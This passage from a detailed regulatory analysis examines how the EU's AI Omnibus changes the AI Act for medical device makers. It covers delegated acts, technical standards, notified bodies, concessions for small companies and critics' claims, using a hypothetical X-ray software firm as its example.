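The Commission must adopt the delegated acts by 2 August 2027. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, which either can extend by another three. They can reject an act but not amend it. If the Commission adopted an act on the deadline, a limit would take effect in early November 2027, or in early February 2028 with an extension. The high-risk duties for devices start six months after the later date.

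No duty is limited until such an act is in force. The Omnibus contains no fallback, so if the Commission is late, or if Parliament or the Council objects, the AI Act's requirements will apply to devices in full from 2 August 2028.

To comply from the first day, the X-ray company would have to prepare much of its AI Act documentation in 2027, before it knew which parts it could leave out. A limit that arrived in February 2028 would save little of that initial cost, though it would make later updates and audits cheaper.

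The Commission can also add limits later. Its power to do so lasts for five years from 27 July 2026 and renews automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council opposes this in time. Either institution can revoke the power at any point, but acts already in force would remain valid.

The politics probably favour a cautious first act. The Council refused to move medical devices to Section B partly because it feared gaps in protection, so it might object to a far-reaching act. Parliament wanted much more relief for companies, but it would gain little by rejecting a cautious act, since companies would then get none.

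As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a draft of the acts or opened a consultation on them. In recital 45, legislators asked it to consult experts while preparing the acts, and to send all documents to Parliament and the Council when it sends them to the member states' experts. The first public sign of which duties the Commission has in mind may come from its meetings with experts.

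### Which duties could qualify?

Quality management is the most promising area for reducing duplicated work. The X-ray company's existing procedures already cover most of what Article 17 requires, and the MDR's quality rules are meant to protect the same patients. Under a delegated act, the company's MDR system could satisfy the requirements for design control, testing and management responsibilities, leaving only Article 17's data management rules in force.

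In a December 2025 presentation to the member states on its proposal (Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII*, 2025), the Commission called Article 17 an essential requirement that notified bodies must check. The Omnibus has since added that check to Article 43(3). If the Commission limits Article 17, it should therefore also make clear that notified bodies have less to assess.

Even then the saving would be modest. The X-ray company would no longer have to show its notified body, item by item, how its quality system satisfies the AI Act, but it would still need every procedure because the MDR requires them. The same is true of any duty that meets the first condition, which is that device law already requires something equivalent. A limit therefore removes little more than the cost of proving compliance twice. That cost, which covers writing the extra documents and paying the notified body to read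 them, is a fraction of the cost of complying.

Some less prominent duties would also be easy to limit. For example, under both laws, manufacturers must keep their documentation for at least ten years, and importers and distributors must check that a product carries the CE marking.

Data governance is a very unlikely candidate. Device law has nothing as detailed as Article 10 of the AI Act, so the Commission would have to argue that general rules on design documentation protect against bias equally well. In recital 37 of the Omnibus, legislators listed bias first among the risks that the AI Act covers beyond product law.

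It is harder to judge whether the MDR can replace the AI Act's requirements on human oversight. In an interview about the separate reform of device law, the researcher Stephen Gilbert told Medical Device Network, a trade news site, that the requirements in Article 14 were "completely needed". The MDR's rules on errors in use may protect patients well enough when a radiologist reads every image, but they are a weaker substitute when AI adjusts the dose in an infusion pump with nobody watching. The Commission could treat these two cases differently, because each act it adopts has to specify the AI systems it covers.

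The duties that cost a device maker most, those on training data and logs, are therefore among the least likely to be lifted. The Commission cannot lift several others, because Article 2(13) does not cover them. These include monitoring after sale (Article 72), even though it is one of the clearer overlaps with the MDR, and the duties of deployers such as hospitals (Article 26).

The lawyer Nils Lölfing, quoted by Eglovitch, describes the power as a mechanism to eliminate redundant requirements, which is accurate if it means that the power can be used to remove them, not that it does so by itself. The Council went further in its June statement, saying that the solution "effectively addresses any possible overlaps". That claim was premature, since speakers at a regulatory conference in Barcelona were still asking for a more streamlined framework for AI in healthcare products in November 2026,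 as RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy* reports.

### Guidance due in 2027

Under Article 96(1)(g), the Commission must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to use the AI Act's existing options for combining documentation, risk management and quality systems with those under product law. The guidelines must avoid duplication and minimise additional burdens, and the Commission must pay particular attention to small companies.

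These guidelines could help the X-ray company more than the delegated acts could, because guidelines can address duties that only partly overlap. The 2025 FAQ encouraged manufacturers to combine their documents but did not show how. A useful guideline would match each item in Article 17 to the MDR document that normally satisfies it and list what is missing. It would do the same for the risk file, perhaps with a worked example of how to record a gap in accuracy between men and women.

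The guidelines will not be binding, so a notified body could still ask for more. They are also due one day before the delegated acts, so unless the Commission prepares the two together, it may publish advice on combining duties that it is about to limit.

In its May 2026 classification guidelines, whose first part is *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*, the Commission planned to work during 2026 on guidelines for those requirements, incident reports, and the research exemptions. Companies had asked for clarity about how the exemptions apply to pre-clinical research and the development of medical products. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to cover deployers' duties, so hospitals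 should eventually get guidelines too.

For monitoring after sale, the Omnibus mainly prevents extra work. The original AI Act required the Commission to impose a binding template for the monitoring plan, and the X-ray company might have had to rearrange its existing MDR plan to fit. Legislators kept the duty to monitor but replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. In a second presentation, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), the Commission told governments that companies had strongly called for this flexibility.

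### What do small companies gain?

The AI Act already made concessions to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in EU law have fewer than 250 staff and a limited turnover or balance sheet. The Omnibus extends several of these concessions to "small mid-caps". Orrick summarises this new category as companies that have outgrown the SME definition but employ fewer than 750 people and have a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

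The X-ray company has 60 staff, so it is an SME, assuming its finances are also within the limits. The table compares it with a device maker with 400 staff, which counts as a small mid-cap.

| Concession | X-ray company, 60 staff | Device maker, 400 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation (Article 11) | Had it already | New |
| Simplified quality management (Article 63) | New, if it has no partner or linked enterprises | Not available |
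| Lower maximum fines (Article 99) | Had them already | New, except for banned practices |

These changes therefore give the X-ray company one benefit and the larger company two. The Commission said in its December 2025 presentation that the simplified routes had not changed in nature, "only the type of company they apply to".

The documentation form could still be useful once the Commission designs it, and notified bodies will have to accept it. The law sets no deadline for the form, although the Commission told governments that it would be ready before the rules apply. However, the form covers only the information the AI Act requires. The MDR has its own list of technical documentation, with no short version for small manufacturers, and the X-ray company must combine both sets of documentation in one file. If the Commission designs the form without device makers in mind, the company may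 find it easier to add a few chapters to its MDR file than to fill in a separate form.

Simplified quality management used to be open only to microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff. Now any SME without "partner" or "linked" enterprises can use it. Broadly, two companies are partners if one owns at least 25% of the other, and linked if one controls the other. Exceptions apply to some investors, such as venture capital funds and universities.

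This proviso could easily exclude the X-ray company. The company would have a partner enterprise if a large maker of X-ray machines bought 30% of its shares. It would have a linked enterprise if it set up a subsidiary to sell its software in the United States, even one with two employees.

The Commission wanted to delete the proviso. It argued in both presentations that the EU's definition of an SME already counts the staff and turnover of partner and linked companies, so a large group could not get the concession through a small subsidiary. This is a good argument, but legislators kept the proviso, and the recital on Article 63 gives no reason.

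A device maker, though, has little to gain. The Commission still has to publish guidelines on which parts of Article 17 a small company may simplify, but the MDR requires a full quality system regardless. The X-ray company could simplify only what the AI Act adds, which is mostly data management, and even there the guidelines must not lower the level of protection. A small company that ranks job applicants could save much more because it has no product law to follow.

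The lower fines reduce the financial risk of a breach, but not anyone's paperwork. Breaches of most high-risk duties carry a maximum fine of €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs. If the X-ray company has a turnover of €8 million, its maximum is €240,000, as it was before the Omnibus. If the company with 400 staff has a turnover of €120 million, its maximum has fallen from €15 million to €3.6 million.

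The Omnibus could add to the X-ray company's work by extending Article 25(4) to AI models. Under this rule, a provider that builds another company's components into a high-risk system needs a written agreement with the supplier on information and technical access. If the X-ray company built its software on an outside supplier's image model, the agreement would have to cover that model. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, points out that breaches of this rule can now lead to fines of up to 3% of turnover. The rule might also help the company, since the supplier now has a stronger reason to hand over the information the company needs for its technical file.

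### Testing on patients before approval

The Omnibus extended Article 60, the AI Act's rule on real-world testing, to medical devices. A test that meets the article's conditions does not count as putting the system into service, so the company does not have to meet all the high-risk requirements first. It still needs a testing plan approved by the authorities and, usually, the informed consent of the people involved.

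The X-ray company might want to try its software in three hospitals before certification, with radiologists seeing the flags as they work. Under the MDR, such a study would probably be a clinical investigation, which has its own application, ethical review and consent rules. Under recital 26, the extension is "without prejudice" to other law on testing such products, so those rules still apply.

The benefit is therefore legal certainty under the AI Act, but the company may need a second testing plan for the same study. The law is unclear on this. On one reading, Article 60 is an additional option that a company running a clinical investigation can ignore. On another, a clinical investigation of a high-risk AI system is also a real-world test, so the company must meet both sets of requirements. The first reading fits the Omnibus's purpose of simplifying the rules, but the Commission should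 confirm it in its guidelines. A single plan accepted under both laws would save the company substantial work, but the Omnibus does not provide for one. It does allow a combined plan in regulatory sandboxes, where the sandbox plan can include the real-world testing plan.

Until August 2028, no device is high-risk under Article 6(1), so companies can continue running clinical investigations under the MDR alone. Even after that date, a company that tests its software only on stored images is unlikely to need Article 60.

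### Sensitive data for bias checks

The X-ray company needs to know the ethnicity of the patients in its test data to check whether its software misses more tumours in some ethnic groups than in others. EU data protection law treats ethnicity as sensitive data and normally forbids using it without a specific justification. The original AI Act provided one in Article 10(5), for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus moves it to Article 4a and extends it to hospitals and other deployers, and to AI that is not high-risk.

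For the X-ray company, the main gain is time. It can use the permission now, before its software is high-risk, and correct a bias well ahead of August 2028. The conditions are strict:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job.
- The company applies technical limits on re-use and strong security, including pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
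- No other party receives or can see the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary.

The Commission had proposed changing "strictly necessary" to "necessary" in the rules on bias testing, but legislators kept the stricter wording. Inside Privacy calls the outcome "a narrow but viable pathway" for such testing.

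Two of the conditions fit medical software badly. The ban on access by other parties is hard to reconcile with Article 43(3), which gives the notified body access to the company's training and testing data. Legislators did not say whether a notified body counts as another party. The duty to delete is a problem for a company that retrains its model twice a year, because it may have to collect the ethnicity data again to check each new version.

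The extension to deployers could avoid both problems. A hospital that already holds the data could run the software on its own patients, compare the results across groups, and send the company only the totals, so the company would never receive anyone's ethnicity. However, the hospital would have to meet the same conditions, and Article 4a does not oblige it to help. The article also does not help where hospitals have not recorded ethnicity.

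Article 4a makes it easier to fulfil a new, detailed duty to look for bias. It does not remove any duplication, because the MDR contains no such detailed duty, but it may help this company more than a shorter form would.

### Measures that do little for devices

Some of the Omnibus's other simplifications, including one on cybersecurity, do not apply to medical devices. Under the new Article 42(3), a high-risk AI system that meets the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products and software, is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Device makers have asked for this kind of shortcut, but it covers only systems within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act, which excludes products covered by the MDR or IVDR.

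Even for other products, the shortcut already existed in the Cyber Resilience Act. Legislators repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible, according to recital 19.

The Omnibus also confirms that manufacturers who follow harmonised standards may still certify their own products without a notified body where product law allows it. This matters for toys, but the option is not open to the X-ray company, because the MDR requires a notified body for a Class IIb device whichever standards its maker follows.

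The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but legislators excluded AI in products covered by Annex I. A company that turned its own model into a diagnostic device would therefore deal with the AI Office about the model and with national authorities about the device.

The Omnibus also calls for joint standards and a single application procedure for notified bodies. Both could reduce duplicated work for device makers if they arrive in time.

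## Will the technical standards and notified bodies be ready by August 2028?

Most of the standards could exist by August 2028, but many companies have to apply for their certificates well before then. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had finished only one of the main standards for the AI Act. The roughly 50 notified bodies for medical devices need a further designation to assess AI under the Act, and their association doubts they will get it in time. Legislators gave late standards and late national authorities as reasons for the delay (recitals 2 and 40 of the Omnibus), so the extra year helps only if both are in place early enough for companies to use them.

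### What a harmonised standard does

Many of the AI Act's requirements are general. Article 10, for instance, requires training data to be sufficiently representative, but does not explain how to measure that. A technical standard turns such a requirement into steps that an engineer can follow and an auditor can check. It gets its legal effect in four stages:

1. The Commission asks the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for a standard.
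2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments on it in a public enquiry.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

After the fourth stage, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers. The burden of proof then shifts to the authorities, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. An annex to each standard shows which clause covers which part of the Act.

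Standards remain voluntary, so the X-ray company could comply without one. But it would have to devise its own method of checking whether its 200,000 images represent its patients, and persuade its notified body that the method satisfies Article 10. This would take both of them longer, and two notified bodies might judge the same method differently.

### One standard finished, the rest in draft

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. It then extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's research service.

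| Subject | Standard | Latest known status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | Published in July, cited in the Official Journal in October |
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft, German public enquiry closed on 11 November |
| Data quality and bias (Article 10) | prEN 18284 and prEN 18283 | Drafts |
| Logs (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft, sent to enquiry on 28 May |
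| Transparency and human oversight (Articles 13 and 14) | prEN 18229-2 and 18229-3 | Drafts |
| Accuracy of image analysis (Article 15) | prEN 18281 | Draft |
| Cybersecurity (Article 15) | prEN 18282 | Draft, sent to enquiry on 7 May |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. The list comes from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal. The German enquiry dates come from DIN (2026), the national standards body. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date of the citation as 14 October 2026.

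Some drafts are far behind schedule. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN 18282* shows that the cybersecurity draft went to enquiry more than eight months after its August 2025 due date. The draft on logs was over 15 months late, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*.

The quality management standard gives a rough idea of how long the remaining stages take. The Commission cited it about a year after its enquiry began in autumn 2025. At the same pace, the standards on logs and cybersecurity would be ready in about May or June 2027. The risk management standard might be ready by September 2027, counting from the start of the German enquiry. One standard is weak evidence for a forecast, but this pace would leave most of a year before August 2028.

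CEN and CENELEC can also skip the final vote on a draft standard if the enquiry goes well, under an emergency decision described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They then deal with the comments in the next version. This saves time, but a company could build its file on a first edition with known faults and have to revise the file soon afterwards.

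The process has drawn complaints about its openness as well as its speed. On 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the organisations develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

Read strictly, the AI Act gives no presumption of conformity to the finished standard, the only one cited so far. The standard covers quality management, a duty in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3 of Chapter III. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Section 2, which the European Commission described in its 2025 request as Articles 9 to 15. A notified body is unlikely to give this much weight, since the Commission itself requested and cited the standard, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a clearer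 route to showing conformity with Article 17.

### How they fit the standards device makers already use

The Commission has cited the European versions of ISO 13485 (quality management) and ISO 14971 (risk management) under the MDR, so manufacturers who follow them are presumed to comply with parts of device law, but this presumption does not extend to the AI Act.

EN 18286 applies to every sector, from recruitment software to lifts. The Commission wanted a new standard because ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management, has different goals and definitions from the Act's. The X-ray company would probably use EN 18286 as a checklist for extending its existing quality system.

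The risk management requirements should also be reasonably compatible. Both the AI Act and ISO 14971 define risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The company could keep its ISO 14971 process and use the new standard for risks to fundamental rights. The details could still change, because the committee has to address the enquiry comments.

The new part of Article 40(2) requires the Commission to ask the standards organisations for "standardisation deliverables" that help companies comply with the AI Act and product law together. These may be harmonised standards or take other forms, which might carry no presumption of conformity. The Commission must make the request "without undue delay", but there is no fixed date. It does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

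Legislators want the joint documents to build on standards that the Commission has already cited under each law (recital 21). For medical devices, quality management is therefore the only subject where work could start now, using EN 18286 and ISO 13485. A joint standard on risk management has to wait until the Commission cites a risk management standard under the AI Act.

The first AI standard took 38 months from request to publication. If the Commission requested a joint standard in January 2027 and it took as long, it would appear in March 2030. Combining two finished texts should be quicker than writing a new one, but publication by August 2028 looks optimistic.

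### Which notified bodies may check the AI requirements?

Normally, a notified body needs a designation under the AI Act before it can assess high-risk AI. In the Omnibus, the European Union made a temporary exception for bodies already notified under the MDR, IVDR or another law in Section A. They can assess AI Act requirements now, if the authority that approved them under device law also checked that they met four conditions in Article 31 of the AI Act:

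- They are independent of the companies they assess.
- Their organisation and procedures protect their impartiality.
- They have enough staff with knowledge of the relevant AI, data and legal requirements.
- They take part in coordination between notified bodies.

The condition on staff is the difficult one, because an authority that approved a body for medical software in 2020 may never have asked whether anyone there could examine a neural network's training data. Team-NB, the European association of medical device notified bodies, thinks a completely new designation under the AI Act might be unavoidable.

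Bodies that use the exception must apply for AI Act designation by 28 January 2028, but it is unclear whether they can keep assessing devices under the Act after that date while they wait for a decision. Recital 18 describes the exception as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk duties for devices begin. A body still waiting for designation could then assess nothing under the AI Act. But Article 43(3), which takes priority over the recital, sets only a deadline for applying and no end date for the power to assess, so a body that applied in time can argue that it may continue. A company choosing a notified body in 2027 should ask when the body plans to apply.

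Article 28(8) lets notified bodies submit a single application and undergo one joint assessment for designation under the AI Act and a product law, but only where the product law provides for it. MedTech Europe had asked for something similar in March. The MDR and IVDR do not yet provide for it, so until the EU amends them, notified bodies have to apply separately, though they can reuse their existing documents and certificates. A body designated under both the MDR and the IVDR needs only one AI Act designation to cover both.

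A national authority's approval of a body does not take effect until the Commission and other member states have had time to object. They have two weeks if the body has an accreditation certificate, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

### The codes that limit a body's work

A designation covers only certain kinds of AI. A notified body applying for one must choose from the codes in Annex XIV, which the Omnibus added. One set of codes identifies the product law and another identifies the technology.

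| Product | Code for the law | Code for the technology |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray software | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0204 (images and video) |
| Program that reads electrocardiograms | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0202 (signals and audio) |
| Program that scores images of tumour tissue | AIP 0112 (IVDR) | AIH 0204 (images and video) |
| X-ray software that also drafts the radiologist's report | AIP 0111 (MDR) | AIH 0204 and AIH 0301 (generative AI) |

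These combinations follow from the wording of the list, which authorities may apply differently. As the last row shows, if the X-ray company adds a report-writing feature, its notified body may lack the code for generative AI. The company would then have to leave out the feature, wait for the body to extend its designation or move to another body. The list also has a code for emerging technologies, including AI agents. The Commission can change the list by delegated act.

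### National authorities are late as well

A notified body applies to an authority in its own country. Member states had to set up their AI Act authorities by 2 August 2025, but most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to the study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*. By April 2026, only six countries had completed or largely completed the task, according to the anonymous tracking site Agent Liability EU (2026), which listed Germany, France and the Netherlands among the 18 furthest behind. The site is a weak source, and some countries may have caught up since.

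Manufacturers can use a notified body in any member state, so a delay in one country affects manufacturers in others. Germany and the Netherlands are home to some of the largest notified bodies for medical devices. If either country were slow, manufacturers across the EU would have to wait or switch to another body.

The Omnibus contains a partial remedy. Under Article 28(9), the authority that already supervises notified bodies under product law also handles their AI Act applications, unless the country chooses a different one. But this rule applies to the single application procedure, which device law does not yet offer.

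### Are there enough notified bodies?

In a survey for the Commission, Gesundheit Österreich, the Austrian public health institute, counted 52 notified bodies under the MDR, the IVDR or both. *Simplification* (2025), a position paper from the German medical technology association BVMed, gave 51 for the MDR alone, almost all of them authorised for medical software.

The number of notified bodies that have applied for or received designation under the AI Act does not appear to be public. The news site BriefGlance reported that the German testing company DEKRA was the first body accredited to assess high-risk AI under the Act, but the accreditation was for biometric systems, not medical devices.

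The MDR's rollout is a reason for caution. The MDR became law in 2017, but Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) shows that only 18 bodies had been designated under it by 2020. The number rose to 42 by 2023. AI Act designation should be quicker, since the bodies already exist and can reuse documents. But they have much less time than they had under the MDR, and even then legislators extended the MDR's main transition periods.

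The same survey shows that the work is unevenly spread. By the end of 2025, two of the association's 41 designated members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the two regulations, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. A late designation for one of the largest bodies would therefore matter far more than a late designation for one of the smaller ones.

Notified bodies may have some spare capacity. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reported that growth in certificates slowed in 2025 and that notified bodies cut staff as their workload fell. This weakens the case for a general shortage, but it doesn't show that the bodies have enough people who understand machine learning. The final law also gives those people more to do, because legislators restored assessors' access to training and testing data, as BSI (2026), itself a notified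 body, had asked.

Team-NB expected that designation could not start until early 2027, which would leave about 18 months for authorities to approve the bodies and for the bodies to assess the devices. It thought these steps "unlikely to be fulfilled in time" and warned of bottlenecks towards the deadline. It said the lack of standards adds to the problem by making assessments more complex. BVMed had asked for at least 24 more months, but the industry got 12.

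The notified bodies' warning about timing is credible because it rests on steps that the law requires and that authorities have been slow to take. But notified bodies also have their own interests. In Team-NB's *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* (2025), they asked the Commission to consider ways of compensating them for extra work caused by incomplete files and repeated tests.

### When does the X-ray company have to apply?

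Suppose the X-ray company has no product on sale before August 2028, so it cannot rely on the grace period. It wants to launch on 2 August with software that meets both laws. It needs about a month after certification to sign the declaration, register the device and prepare the release, so it should have its certificate by 1 July.

The length of the review is an assumption. A first MDR certificate commonly takes a year or more, and the AI requirements are new to both manufacturers and notified bodies.

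| Length of review | Latest date to submit the file | Help likely to be available by then |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1 January 2028 | Commission guidelines and several standards, if there are no further delays |
| 12 months | 1 July 2027 | Quality management standard, perhaps those on logs and cybersecurity |
| 18 months | 1 January 2027 | Quality management standard only |

Six months might be enough for a change to a product that the notified body already knows, but it is too risky to rely on for a first certificate. If the review takes 12 months, the last workable submission date is 1 July 2027, which leaves no time for a second round of questions. A cautious company would allow 18 months and submit at the start of 2027.

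Both earlier dates fall before August 2027, when the Commission's guidelines and delegated acts are due. The company would have to write its chapters on training data, the hardest new part of the file, without the guidelines and probably without a finished standard. It could use the drafts, but they give no presumption of compliance and may change.

The company could submit the MDR part first and add the AI chapters later, if its notified body agrees. It should be wary of sending an incomplete file just to get a place in the queue, since Team-NB says these cause extra review rounds and delays.

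### If the standards slip again

The high-risk duties will start on 2 August 2028 whether or not the standards are ready, because the final law dropped the Commission's proposal to tie the start date to the standards. For medical devices, keeping that link would not have delayed the duties beyond that date, though it could have brought them forward.

Legislators asked the Commission in recital 40 to have supporting measures in place "in due time", but set no consequence for failing to do so. If the standards organisations do not deliver what the Commission requested, Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission, under certain conditions, to write "common specifications" itself. These give the same presumption of compliance as the standards would. A company may use another method, but must justify that it is at least equivalent.

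Common specifications could replace a late standard, such as one on data, but they would not help if the X-ray company's notified body had no power to assess AI in summer 2028. That body could not certify the software, even with a perfect technical file. The company would have to find another body or postpone the launch, unless Parliament and the Council changed the dates again.

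## Did the deal cut deadlines but not bureaucracy?

For makers of medical devices, the answer is mostly yes. The deal gave them an extra year but left nearly all their duties in place. Any cut in duplicated work depends on rules that the Commission has until August 2027 to adopt. But the grace period, which critics tend to overlook, could spare some companies the cost of the AI Act for years. The evidence is much weaker for some critics' claim that the Act is already keeping medical AI out of Europe.

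The phrase comes from an article in the digital health publication ICT&health, *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* (2026), published eleven days after the deal. "Cuts" here means "postpones". ICT&health argues that the AI Act burdens medical companies with heavy documentation, vague definitions, missing standards and overlap with device law, and that some useful products have become unavailable in Europe as a result. In its view, the deal eased the pressure but changed little else. Despite the delay, companies still have to comply with the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), data protection law, the Data Act, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive and the rules of the European Health Data Space.

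### Four claims checked against the law

ICT&health's central claim, that the philosophy of the AI Act remains largely intact, is correct for medical devices. From August 2028 the X-ray company will have to manage risks, document its training data, keep logs and design for human oversight, much as it would have under the 2024 text. Legislators departed from the Act's single set of rules by moving machinery to its own sector law and letting the Commission limit duties that product law already covers, but neither change has yet relieved device makers of any duties.

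The article is less fair about human oversight. It says the Act requires oversight even where AI might outperform people. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but it does not require a doctor to approve every result.

The deal simplifies some paperwork for small and medium-sized companies but does not exempt them from the high-risk requirements. ICT&health also reports that it introduces exemptions for these companies. *EU AI Act implementation*, a commentary by public policy professor Philip Haynes for the ALFIE research project, is more accurate and describes simplified obligations for smaller organisations.

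The Omnibus contains no general rule relaxing requirements for systems that support decisions rather than make them, and the claim that it does is the most misleading one. The closest provision, Article 6(3), exempts some systems that perform narrow or preparatory tasks, but it was in the original Act and applies only to the uses listed in Annex III. Under the new definition, whether a component is a "safety component" depends on its purpose and the danger if it fails, not on who makes the final decision.

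Device law suggests the opposite. Rule 11 puts software that supplies information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher. The X-ray software is high-risk even though it only supports a radiologist. ICT&health itself lists "critical decision support systems" among the products whose duties start in August 2028. A company that believed the claim about relaxed requirements could stop preparing for duties that still apply to it.

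ICT&health gives August 2026 as the original start date for high-risk systems, including those used in healthcare, but the date for medical devices was August 2027. MedTech Europe (2026) made the same mistake in its reaction of 4 June, while its German counterpart BVMed had given the right date in March. *EU AI Act application for high-risk AI medical devices delayed* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, also described a 12-month delay.

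### Too many procedures, or too many rules?

Critics of the deal want different things. Many device makers say they accept the AI Act's requirements but want them in one law and want to prove compliance only once. Others think the requirements are too demanding or apply too widely, whichever law contains them.

MedTech Europe places itself in the first camp. In April, during the negotiations, it published *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, which praised Parliament for moving the high-risk requirements for devices without deleting or weakening them. The paper welcomed the delay but added that "what must not be delayed is the substance". After the deal, MedTech Europe asked legislators to put the requirements into device law "with no duplication of conformity assessment obligations".

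The AI Act already grants part of that request, since one assessment covers both laws, but that assessment still has two sets of requirements to satisfy.

MedTech Europe's position is also in tension with its statement on the day of the deal that adding the AI Act to device law "does not raise the bar" for safety. If that is right, there is little reason to copy the Act's requirements faithfully into the MDR, and the objection is to their substance after all. This helps explain why opponents of the transfer did not trust it. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), for example, warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful obligations.

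By 4 June MedTech Europe sounded milder. It said the delay reflected one of its key recommendations and noted the "potential mechanism" for limiting duplicated requirements. The Commission has not yet used that mechanism.

German industry associations also object mostly to procedure. ZVEI, which represents the electrical and digital industry, complained in *Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus* (2026) about laborious double testing of industrial robots and other products. It also backed the Commission's plan to put the whole assessment procedure for AI devices into the MDR, according to the German trade magazine E-HEALTH-COM (2026). BVMed wants to avoid double regulation, parallel reporting duties and contradictory requirements, among other things, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *AI-Act für Medizinprodukte mit MDR verzahnen, MDR als lex specialis bestätigen* (2025).

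The complaint about reporting is the weakest of these, because the AI Act already leaves most incident reports on medical devices to the MDR. Contradictory requirements would be more serious, because a company cannot resolve them by merging documents. So far, though, most differences between the two laws are gaps a company can fill rather than contradictions.

Before the deal, SPECTARIS, an association whose members include medical technology companies, joined others in warning of a bureaucratic overload that would hold back innovation. Their proposals concerned national legislation, standards and guidance, so they were asking for better implementation as much as for fewer duties. After the deal, Elektroniknet's *Wo es regulatorisch gerade (und immer noch) hakt*, a June overview of positions from BVMed, ZVEI and SPECTARIS, listed the Omnibus alongside other concerns, including hospital reform,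 packaging law and rules on PFAS chemicals. It warns that national reforms could open new gaps where the EU provides relief.

The German diagnostics association VDGH wants device law to take priority and wants the AI Act to exempt AI that companies use commercially in research. An explicit exemption would clarify how far the Act's existing research exemption covers commercial work, but it would also narrow the Act's scope.

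The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo goes furthest. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), published on 1 September, Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and objects to overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk AI. The essay argues that the Act's problems lie in its design, so more time cannot solve them:

- Standards meant for every sector may be workable in one and close to meaningless in another.
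- A single assessment helps only if enough notified bodies are competent to carry it out.
- Regulatory sandboxes protect companies from fines if they follow the agreed plan in good faith, but not from liability for harm, so they offer little in return for close supervision.

Raposo adds that complicated rules favour companies with money and lawyers and do not necessarily protect fundamental rights any better. This matters for a company of 60 people, which has to read the same two laws as a multinational.

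The warning about notified bodies matches what their association expects. The point about standards is weaker for medical devices than for many other products, because device makers can already build on established standards for quality and risk management. The first AI Act standard, on quality management, was also officially cited six weeks after the essay appeared. Raposo suggests that a start-up may remain unsure whether it faces one assessment regime or several, but the law provides a single procedure for a device that needs a notified body.

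Raposo complains of excessive demands but does not name a duty in Articles 9 to 15 that legislators should repeal. Most of the examples are about unfinished standards, scarce assessors and authorities with unclear roles. If the EU solved those problems, much of the argument would no longer apply, even with every requirement still in place.

| Critic | Main objection | Would AI rules inside device law be enough? |
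|---|---|---|
| MedTech Europe | Two sets of requirements for one product | Yes, by its own account |
| ZVEI and BVMed | Double testing, parallel duties | Largely |
| VDGH | Overlap, and rules for commercial research | Only in part |
| Raposo | Heavy demands, and a system that is not ready | Probably not |
| ICT&health | The Act's general approach, and the number of other laws | No |

Not everyone who works with these rules every day wants as little regulation as possible. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Euro Convergence* on 8 May that regulators and industry representatives at a conference in Lisbon wanted simpler rules but feared that oversimplifying could lead to more regulation later. According to RAPS, the speakers in Barcelona who asked for a more streamlined framework in November also warned against relying too much on AI.

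### How much money is at stake?

The EU institutions say the deal saves companies money. Marilena Raouna, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs, said it supports companies "by reducing recurring administrative costs", ICT&health reported. The Council later said the new power to limit duties deals with any overlaps.

For device makers, both statements are forecasts. It is hard to name a recurring cost that the Omnibus has already removed for the X-ray company. Legislators dropped the binding template for monitoring plans, but that only spared the company a future cost. Raouna's claim may hold better for small companies outside product law.

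Neither side gives figures for medical devices. ICT&health, Raposo and MedTech Europe's two statements on the deal describe a burden without quantifying it, and Raouna does not quantify the saving.

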